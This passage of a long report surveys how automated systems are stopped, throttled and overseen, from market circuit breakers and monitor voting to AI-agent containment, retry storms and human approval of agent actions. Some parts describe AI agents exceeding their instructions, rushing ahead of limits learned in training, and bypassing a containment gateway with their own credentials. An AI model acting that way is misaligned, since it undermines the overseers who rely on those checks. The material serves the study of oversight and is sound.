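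Subrahmanyam suggested in 1995 that halts could be partly random, so that traders could not time their sales to get in before them. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises keeping thresholds wide in markets where large moves are normal and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Judging disorder is harder for regulators than reading a price index, and a fast crash may not leave enough time for it.

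### Software that anticipates a stop

The magnet effect occurs only when participants can predict the stop, would lose something from it and can act earlier to avoid the loss. Their early action must also push the measured quantity towards the threshold. A coolant pump meets none of these conditions, and neither does most ordinary software. For example, a payment program that sends one charge per order does not send extra charges when it nears a rate limit.

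A halt can work just by letting time pass, if nothing anticipates it. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market that receives a burst of erroneous orders for a fixed period. That period continues to run while trading is halted, so fewer erroneous orders reach the market and the price moves less.

Software can produce the magnet effect without understanding anything about halts. A programmer may write a trading algorithm that sells faster as the market approaches the threshold for a halt. Training can produce a similar effect if a system learns by trial and error, is rewarded for completed work and often hits a limit during training, because behavior that finishes more work before the limit earns more reward. People around the software can also anticipate a stop, as when engineers rush out changes the day before a holiday freeze.

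The design of the limit can remove the incentive to rush. Suppose ten programs share 10,000 calls an hour, and all ten must stop when the calls run out. A program that makes its calls early gets more done, so if all ten are tuned to finish as much work as possible, the hour's supply may be gone in minutes. If each program has its own 1,000 calls instead, it can't take calls from the others by rushing. The operator can also make any new program draw on the allowance of the one that started it, so that the total stays capped even if a failure starts new programs.

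An effect like Subrahmanyam's two-market result also occurs in software, even when no one anticipates the stop. Many programs switch to a second server when the first refuses a request, so throttling the first moves the load to the second, which may have no limit.

### Voting among monitors

Spurious trips, in which a monitor triggers a stop when nothing is wrong, are a more ordinary harm. Adding monitors to catch more failures also raises the chance of a false alarm. For example, a monitor might miss only one real failure in a hundred but trip spuriously in one month out of ten.

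With two such monitors, the operator can stop the system when either one trips, which engineers call one-out-of-two voting. A failure now gets through only if both miss it, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a month passes without a false trip only if both stay quiet, so the chance of a false trip rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Three monitors allow two-out-of-three voting, in which any two can stop the system. If each monitor makes an error with probability *p*, the chance that at least two of them make it is

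3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For misses this gives about 0.0003, and for false trips about 0.03. Two-out-of-three voting is therefore better than a single monitor on both counts.

The choice depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with a false trip. If a real failure occurs in one month out of a hundred, adding a second monitor under one-out-of-two voting is worthwhile only if a missed failure does more than 900 times as much harm as a false trip. One-out-of-two voting is better than two-out-of-three only if that ratio exceeds about 81,000, ignoring the price of the third monitor. Two-out-of-three voting is also slower than its fastest monitor, because a second monitor has to agree.

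All of this assumes that the monitors fail independently. If a power supply they share fails, or a technician sets all of them wrongly, they fail together. Engineers describe this with a beta factor, the share of a monitor's failures that also affect the others. The table compares independent monitors with monitors that have a beta factor of one tenth for both kinds of error.

| Arrangement | Misses, independent | False trips, independent | Misses, one tenth shared | False trips, one tenth shared |
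|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.0011 | 0.18 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.0012 | 0.03 |

This modest overlap makes misses eleven times as common under one-out-of-two voting and four times as common under two-out-of-three. Adding more monitors barely helps, because no voting rule can reduce the miss rate below the 0.001 that all the monitors share. Voting still removes most false trips.

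Monitors built on the same AI model may share far more of their errors. If three identical copies read the same output and always return the same verdict, they amount to one monitor, with a miss rate of 0.01 and a false-trip rate of 0.10 whatever the voting rule. Giving the copies different instructions may make their verdicts differ somewhat, but they still share any flaws the model acquired in training. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may also approve that agent's mistakes.

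An operator can measure the overlap by planting known faults and checking how often a second monitor misses the ones that the first missed. If the monitors are independent, the second should miss about 1 percent of these. If it misses 30 percent, both will miss 0.3 percent of all failures, which is thirty times the rate for independent monitors. The test has to be large, since the first monitor will miss only about ten of a thousand planted faults. Pairing monitors that use different kinds of evidence is probably a better use of money than adding copies of the same monitor. For example, one could read an agent's messages while another checks the bank balance.

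### Safety devices that cause accidents

Perrow objected to added safety devices in general, because each is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. One of his cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Its builders had fixed zirconium plates in the bottom of the vessel to spread out the fuel if the core ever melted. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

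In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes similar cases in the control of American nuclear weapons. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. Its crew had been keeping watch over the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber together, much as they would in a real attack. In software, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare set off an outage in December 2025 by using a kill switch.

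Extending the voting example shows when another monitor does net harm. Suppose again that a real failure occurs in one month out of a hundred and that any one monitor can stop the system, but that each monitor also has a 1 in 100,000 chance per month of causing an accident itself. With no monitor, the chance of an accident is 1,000 in 100,000 per month. One monitor cuts it to 11 in 100,000, and a second cuts it to about 2.1. A third raises it to about 3, because it adds its own risk and has almost no missed failures left to catch. Perrow's objection is therefore much stronger against adding monitors to a well-protected system than against installing the first one.

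In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan adds two ways in which backups change people's behaviour. Each guard may relax because others are also watching, and managers may use the extra protection to run the system harder. Running a system harder is often the reason for adding protection, as when better brakes let a railway run faster trains, but it becomes dangerous when managers overestimate the protection they have added. Suppose a company adds a second monitor and expects misses to fall a hundredfold because it assumes the two monitors are independent. It then lets failures become a hundred times as common, expecting the same number of accidents as before. If the monitors share a tenth of their misses, misses fall only about ninefold, and accidents become eleven times as common.

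High-reliability researchers, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reply that some organisations manage redundancy well. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants with good safety records. On a carrier's flight deck, several people watch the same landing, and even a junior sailor may call it off. Unlike duplicate valves, people can question one another and notice when a colleague has stopped paying attention. But an aircraft that breaks off its landing can usually circle and try again. Because of this slack, a needless stop does little harm, so the crew's success is weaker evidence about systems that cannot wait.

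Dulac and colleagues made the safety engineers' reply to Perrow along with their case for decoupling, and it fits some devices better than others. A fixed cap on payment size takes a few lines of code that depend on almost nothing else. By contrast, a monitor that reads every message and can shut down every server is connected to the whole system, so a fault in it can spread widely. Accident reports cannot show how often such devices do net harm, because they record the accidents a device caused but seldom those it prevented.

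## Experiments on stopping and throttling software

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. If one agent produces a wrong result, others may have read it before an alarm goes off. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an operator can still save at that point. Airlock is a control system for groups of agents. The evidence comes from 1,832 runs on a small network of computers, 161 runs in which language models controlled real lamps, and 24,266 simulated runs.

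### Faults that have already spread

One of the test programs runs a smart home. At the start, a planning agent sends out a device schedule. An assistant reads it and answers a request every two seconds, switching a desk lamp for 30 percent of them. A third agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The researchers planted a wrong entry in the schedule. The assistant keeps the conversation history, so all its answers and lamp commands are wrong after it reads the entry.

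In the runs with a late alert, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, typically after seven wrong lamp commands had gone through. Thirteen more would follow, the first 7.6 seconds later. Deleting commands from a queue would have achieved little, because the agents had not yet issued the remaining ones. In seven other test programs, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that a stop could still prevent.

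The table shows what happened after the late alert under different responses, as averages per run.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
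| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, selective cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule does nothing here because the assistant has already read it. When the alert came before the assistant's first read, the same block kept all 45 answers correct. Blocking every device command protects the lamp but also disables the agent that was working properly.

Airlock depends on a record of which agent read what. Each agent sends its messages and device commands through a local program, which logs them and can hold them back. When an alert identifies a faulty output, a central controller follows the log forward to find everything that used that output. Full quarantine pauses all the affected agents. The selective cut looks for the set of blocks that separates those agents from the protected devices while interrupting the least healthy work. This is a version of the minimum-cut problem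 from graph theory. In the smart home, the selective cut withdraws the assistant's permission to switch the lamp and leaves the rest running.

In this example, full quarantine does no better than stopping the planner's team. The selective cut leaves the assistant giving about 33 wrong answers per run, because the researchers had classified its replies as harmless. The amount of good work a selective stop saves therefore depends on what the operator counts as harm.

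Airlock's advantage is clearer in the other test programs, where faults crossed from one team to another. Stopping the faulty agent's team prevented all further harm in only 15 of 54 runs, and blocking its output did so in 3. Stopping every task downstream of the fault did so in all 54, but a median of 38 percent of the healthy work at risk survived. Both versions of Airlock also prevented all further harm in all 54 runs, and they kept 83 percent of that work with full quarantine and 100 percent with selective cut.

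Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls built into two widely used agent frameworks. In Google's A2A, cancelling the faulty agent stopped the harm in 12 of 42 runs, while cancelling everything always stopped it but preserved none of the work. In LangGraph, returning to a checkpoint from before the fault and rerunning everything stopped the harm, but it preserved only 16 percent of the work and repeated 25 device actions. Airlock's selective cut preserved between 68 and 96 percentage points more work than LangGraph's controls.

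Full quarantine is probably good enough for most purposes. It needs fewer than half as many control messages as the selective cut, and the difference in work saved was statistically significant only when the fault spread very fast. In those cases, quarantine saved 54 percent of the work and the selective cut saved 100 percent.

The runs with real lamps used six combinations of language models to prepare meeting rooms from a shared calendar. When the researchers corrupted one booking, the model that read it always accepted it. The agents then carried out 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert without containment, and none with Airlock. The selective cut also kept an assistant answering five of six questions correctly, whereas full quarantine stopped it from answering.

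### Counting only the stops that arrive in time

The selective cut applies the timing condition for automatic stops to each possible block separately. It counts a block only if

time now + planning allowance + command delay < deadline

where the deadline is the earliest moment at which the harmful action could happen. Zhan and colleagues allowed 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for the command to take effect. If a wrong lamp command could fire in 300 milliseconds, the controller gives no credit to a block that might need 450, and has to find another way of preventing the harm.

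The 400-millisecond allowance came from pilot runs, in which 99 percent of commands took effect within 329 milliseconds even at the slowest site. In the main runs, the 99th percentile at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds, nearly six times the allowance. Delays measured on a quiet system are therefore a poor guide to delays during an incident. Airlock partly protects against this by first imposing a broad temporary hold if time looks short, and lifting it only after every site has confirmed that the narrower blocks are working. Confirmation took 180 milliseconds in the median run.

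The researchers tested the rule itself by adding delays of one and four seconds. With the rule, no harmful action got through after the alert. A version that ignored deadlines let one through across 12 runs at the four-second delay. This difference is weak evidence for the rule, though ignoring deadlines has no obvious benefit.

### What Airlock takes for granted

In the main comparisons, the test software supplied the alert and correctly identified the source of the fault. In practice, an operator may see only a symptom, such as the wrong lamp coming on. Zhan and colleagues tested this situation in 36 runs, starting containment from the agent that showed the symptom. Harm continued in nine runs, including every run in which the fault was in the original plan, because other branches had read the same plan.

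Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its time limit. Finding an error that breaks neither rule, such as a wrong calendar entry, requires a monitor that judges content or behaviour, and such monitors can be badly wrong. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents at a financial institution with an alarm for changes in their reasoning. When the threshold was set by a common method, the alarm flagged about 90 percent of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier. A quarantine system connected to that alarm would have paused them needlessly. A better-matched calibration removed the problem.

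The tests also assume that agents do not try to evade the stop and that every outside action passes through the controlled gateway. An agent with its own password for a device could bypass the gateway. Airlock also cannot undo completed actions or clean an agent's memory.

Scale is a more immediate limit. With 63 agents, the controller still reached a first decision in under half a second, and sites typically confirmed its commands in about 40 milliseconds. But the logs that showed where the fault had spread arrived 50 to 90 seconds late in the largest configuration. Harm continued in 21 of 22 runs. Nearly all of the delay came from collecting the logs, so faster stop commands would not have helped. Airlock never falsely reported that it had contained a fault.

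### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overload may continue after its original cause is removed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases in which a brief disturbance overloads a system and the system's own reactions then keep it overloaded. Retries are the most common reason. A program that gets no answer sends its request again, which helps if the message was lost but makes an overload worse.

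Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 per step and resend any request that has waited four steps. If a surge leaves more than 140 requests in the queue, new requests wait longer than four steps, so clients send each of them at least twice. The load rises to at least 60 requests per step, and the queue keeps growing after the surge has passed. The server then uses much of its capacity to answer requests it has already answered.

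*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found that retries sustained more than half of the 21 public incidents it identified. The researchers also reproduced the effect with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. Clients sent about 6,200 requests a second and retried each up to four times after a three-second timeout. The researchers then briefly reduced the main server's processing power.

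| Cut in processing power | Duration | Client load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | normal | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 30% lower | recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients ended up making about 20,000 attempts a second, and only about 600 succeeded, although the processing power had returned long before. One second made the difference between a brief slowdown and a lasting failure, so a stop that comes slightly late may have to end a much harder problem than the one it was meant to prevent. In the fourth run, the lighter load left enough slack to absorb the same disturbance.

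Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system is certain to recover once the disturbance ends:

normal load < normal capacity / largest amplification

Amplification is the factor by which the feedback multiplies the load, divides the capacity, or both. If clients may retry once, they can at most double the load, so the simulated server would be safe below 17.5 requests per step. With four retries, the limit falls to 7. Without a cap on retries, no load is safe. Few operators want to leave that much capacity idle, and many deliberately run above the limit. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90 percent of them, but it will be overloaded if the cache fails.

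### Limiting retries and shedding load

Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that capping retries per request does not eliminate the problem. In their example, with a cap of one retry per request, the system can still receive 60 requests per step against a capacity of 35.

A *retry budget* instead limits retries to a share of all traffic. If retries could add only 10 percent, the clients would send at most 33 requests per step and the queue would drain. A fixed percentage needs one setting. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes a budget that adjusts to the failure rate and shrinks immediately when an overloaded service sends a warning. This adaptive budget needs very little computation, but engineers have to tune five settings and keep the warning signal consistent across services. According to the paper, it may not be worthwhile for a team that already has a simple budget.

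*RetryGuard* (2025) tests a blunter rule on a small demonstration application. If a service rejects more than 20 percent of its requests for 30 seconds, RetryGuard turns off all retries at that service, then restores them gradually after rejections fall. This prevented a retry storm and cut total memory use by 55 percent, because the platform started fewer extra copies of the overloaded service. The MongoDB system took ten seconds to enter its lasting failure, so a 30-second wait would be too long to prevent it. RetryGuard should still be able to end the failure by removing the retries that sustain it.

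Two other remedies worked in the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues. With exponential backoff, clients wait longer before each successive retry, which ends the loop but makes some users wait. The server can also handle original requests before retries, so that the 30 originals always fit within the capacity of 35, however many retries the clients send. This adds no waiting, but the server has to be able to tell retries from original requests.

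Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the rest can succeed. Operators used it in over half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, often without knowing how much to shed. In the simulated example, refusing a third of new requests would leave 20 per step, but clients would still send each one twice, so the queue would keep growing.

In a load test at Twitter, shedding load was not enough to restore the service. A peak in load increased the number of waiting jobs, which filled the servers' memory. The software then spent more time clearing memory and less on the jobs, so more of them piled up. Operators began shedding load about 35 minutes after the peak, and again 23 minutes later. During the second round, the load was more than 20 percent lower than before the peak, yet the share of successful requests was still falling. It stayed below target until the operators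 restarted the service.

Such failures are hard to predict because a vulnerable system may run normally for months. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* combines mathematical models, simulators and small working copies of a service to find the settings at which the service becomes vulnerable. So far the method covers fairly simple services that answer requests from a queue.

### Breakers that cut off healthy service

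A software circuit breaker goes further than a retry budget by temporarily blocking every call to a failing service. *Circuit Breakers, Discovery, and API Gateways in Microservices* (2016) notes that a breaker inside the client keeps all of that client's traffic away from the service, while one inside the service still uses the service's resources to reject calls.

A circuit breaker can cause an outage if its failure threshold is too low. *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts* (2026) tested software that adjusts breaker settings while a service runs. A bug set the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 percent, so every breaker opened on the first error. In two test scenarios, 94.5 and 97.4 percent of user requests failed. The controlling software measured error rates of only 0.10 and 0.06 percent because it did not count calls refused by the breakers as errors. It also measured unusually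 fast responses because those calls had near-zero durations.

The first version of the study reported these results as a success. The researchers found the mistake when they compared the controller's figures with those of the program that simulated the users. After the repair, 0.1 and 6.0 percent of requests failed. An operator who measures only the requests that a breaker lets through can make the same mistake, because a stricter breaker makes the remaining traffic look better.

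Other settings can have the same effect as a low threshold. In *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), engineers at Netflix deliberately slowed a service by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program's timeout was so long that all the threads it used to make calls were soon tied up waiting for replies. Its breaker then served substitute responses to everyone for a time. The remedy was a shorter timeout. In a cache experiment by Huang and colleagues, however, lengthening the timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable, because slow replies could still arrive and refill the cache. No setting is safe everywhere, so engineers need to test their own systems under load.

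Engineers can also make a needless trip less harmful. *Towards Soft Circuit Breaking in Service Meshes via Application-agnostic Caching* (2021) proposes returning a stored earlier reply instead of an error message. That works for a product description, but an old bank balance might mislead the customer. Huang and Fox, in *Cheap Recovery*, describe a storage system in which any server can restart without making its data unavailable. Since a mistaken restart does little harm, operators can use simple alarms that react quickly but are often wrong. This eases the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms, but only for systems that can restart with so little disruption.

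### Spending caps on AI agents

Operators often limit how much an AI agent may use on a task, usually by capping tokens, the fragments of text for which providers charge. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a cap reduces the work completed. They had language models repair faulty computer programs in 5,835 runs. The main comparison covered 136 tasks with four runs each. The agent solved 73.5 percent without a cap and 53.5 percent with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The tokens used per solved task fell from 13,720 to 1,179.

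Much of that saving probably came from ending runs that would have failed anyway. A quarter of the uncapped runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens without solving the task. At nearly 40,000 tokens each, they would account for almost all of the average of 10,088 tokens per run. A looser cap might therefore have saved most of the tokens while losing fewer tasks. A smaller test on 18 tasks supports the idea that looser caps lose fewer tasks, with success rates of 63, 71 and 82 percent under caps of one, two and four attempts.

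Telling the agent about its budget did not help. It solved 57.9 percent of tasks when the prompt stated the cap and 60.7 percent when the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A weaker model solved 11 percent of its tasks without a cap and none with one. All these tasks were short repairs by fairly small models, so the exact losses may not carry over to the long projects that companies now give to stronger agents.

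Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had five million tokens to build cheap programs that could replace a language model on a task, and many ran out. When the researchers removed the limit, some agents did substantially better, but most still fell short for other reasons. Relating spending to scores within a cap is a poor substitute for comparing results with and without it. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting tasks under dollar budgets, notes that hard tasks probably use more tokens and still score lower, which can make spending look useless.

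A generous spending cap may interrupt very few tasks. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) capped spending at 3 to 10 dollars per task, and its agent never reached the cap on any of four benchmarks. A rival agent that ran without a cap spent more than 5 dollars on one or two of 80 tasks in each round of one benchmark, and once spent 12.66 dollars. A five-dollar cap would have stopped only those runs. It would still have let an agent waste nearly five dollars on a task, so it limits runaway spending but doesn't prevent ordinary inefficiency.

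A limit on the number of steps is a poor substitute for a limit on spending. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overspent, found operators using step limits to control spending. An agent usually rereads its whole history at each step, so later steps cost more. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, doubling the limit from ten steps to twenty raises the maximum number of tokens read from 55,000 to 210,000 and nearly quadruples the possible bill.

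There seems to be no comparable experiment on rate limits for AI agents, such as a cap on actions per minute. Spending caps are a weak guide to how much rate limits would hurt performance, because an agent that exhausts its budget abandons the task, whereas one that reaches a rate limit can finish later if the task has no deadline.

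## Studies of people who must step in

The response time of a manual override includes the time a person takes to notice the alarm, work out what it means and act. The best measurements of that delay come from cars that drive themselves but signal the driver to take over in situations they cannot handle.

### Taking back the wheel

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Researchers in these studies timed how long after an alert or visible hazard the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

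Drivers who are slow to take over could sometimes have been faster. They took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency, and the slowest group had a one-minute countdown. Other delays are harder to avoid. In direct comparisons, drivers holding a phone or similar device took 1.33 seconds longer. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual alert, although few studies tested this. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also found that alerts speed drivers up. But it links heavier traffic to quicker takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower ones when drivers had to watch for other vehicles.

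The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency handovers and found that drivers with a second task took longer to take over, and their times varied more. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the 26 drivers in the experiment needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

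Even a much narrower spread would leave some drivers slow to take over. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in fifty would need more than 7 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions are outliers of this kind. They also point out that the 129 studies measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

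In a 2014 simulator study, *Transition to manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues switched off the automated driving either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road. Drivers steered better when they could expect the switch to manual control, but in both cases they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

A person who only has to stop a system may therefore do much better than one who has to take over its work. But the AI agent in the earlier example, which makes 50 paid calls a second, would still make another 136 calls in the 2.72 seconds an average driver takes to reach for the brake.

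### Why supervisors miss faults

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A machine takes over the routine work that keeps an operator skilled, and leaves the operator with the rare cases it cannot handle. The more reliable the machine, the less practice the operator gets before a hard case arrives. In the driving experiments, people got faster with practice, and their second takeover was one second quicker on average than their first. A driver whose car needs help once a year may never get that benefit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents create the same problem, because long use weakens the skills people need to check an agent's work.

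Attention also fades when a watcher rarely finds anything. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that found a similar decline in people supervising Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

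A third problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine indicates, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it facing the same events.

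### A duty to stop

Airline pilots have a way to abandon a landing and a rule about when to use it. Airlines set limits on speed, position and rate of descent for the last part of an approach. If the aircraft is outside those limits, the approach counts as unstable and the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. In the 2017 final report of its go-around project, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that crews do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

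Lack of skill or equipment cannot explain a figure that low, because every airline pilot trains to go around. A more likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing. A crew that ignores the rule usually arrives on time and learns nothing about the danger, while a crew that obeys it must explain a delay. Unlike the riders who passed the stop button at Davis station, pilots have a duty to act, but they mostly carry on anyway, as a trader may click past warnings to finish an order. An operator who relies on a manual stop therefore needs evidence that people use it in time, because neither a working control nor a written rule guarantees that.

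### Approving an action before it happens

People can supervise an AI agent by approving its actions beforehand, watching it work, or checking the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they also limit what an agent may do and draft plans with it before it starts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person has different information at each of these stages. Someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and a request for approval that arrives after an irreversible action can only inform the person of it.

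Requiring approval beforehand gives the firmest control, because nothing happens until the person decides. But the agent can then work no faster than its supervisor, who is under pressure to approve without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of prompts if that many were harmless, so these figures don't prove carelessness. The experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

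People are more careful with some approvals than others. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often than commands and are easier to judge, which probably explains much of the difference.

Many users remove the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In response, the company offers auto mode, in which a second AI model reads the riskier commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

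Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through. If their refusals had been statistically independent of auto mode's blocks, they would have refused about sixteen. Having a person review every command as well would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

This was a vendor's test of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Auto mode also did worse in an earlier test, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Employees had caught some of these cases by refusing the action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

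Prompts also reduce output. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). The company did not assign them to auto mode at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who adopts it early.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured these drawbacks in a controlled study. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The last group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

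| Arrangement | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI review first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. They also refused about 6 percent of the actions the task required, compared with about 3 percent under AI review. Removing eight harmless prompts did not improve people's judgment of the other ten.

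The standing rules protected people least because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The difference between standing rules and AI review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later and did not assign them randomly.

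Some of the excess actions were fairly harmless. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, this group blocked about two thirds of the excess actions. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, about spending money or reading private messages.

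### Watching while the agent works

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, which found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns to 9 percent. The change may reflect skill at supervising, but experienced users also set harder tasks, and the figures do not measure how many interruptions prevented harm.

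Monitoring lets the agent run at its own speed, so it works only if the person notices a fault in time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched OpenAI's web agent Operator deal with dark patterns, which are page designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people overseeing the agent fell for dark patterns less often than people doing the task themselves. But the overseers often avoided the patterns by ending the task, and they missed some of the agent's actions because the screen changed too fast. They were also watching recordings they could control, which is easier than catching a live agent's mistakes.

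Much of the benefit of supervision may come before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they appeared. An operator worried about speed therefore has a reason to spend a supervisor's time on the plan.

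Working through a task with the agent can also help people catch errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that breaks its work into steps that the user can inspect and change. The 16 participants found errors that a review at the end would have missed. This approach requires an agent that waits for the user between steps, and steps that are few enough to follow and large enough to be meaningful.

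Neither condition holds when one person supervises many agents. Ten agents that each act every two seconds take 18,000 actions an hour. At the eight seconds per decision in Yan's study, one supervisor can judge 450 of them, or 2.5 percent, and the rest wait in a queue or go unchecked. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the hazards of large deployments, where oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. An automatic monitor can pick out the actions that deserve attention, but Partnership on AI warns in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that a badly calibrated one may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

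### Checking the finished work

People can review finished work at any time, as long as somebody can still undo it. For example, a reviewer can reject code that no customer has used yet, but not a payment that has already gone out.

People who have enough time do not always use it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

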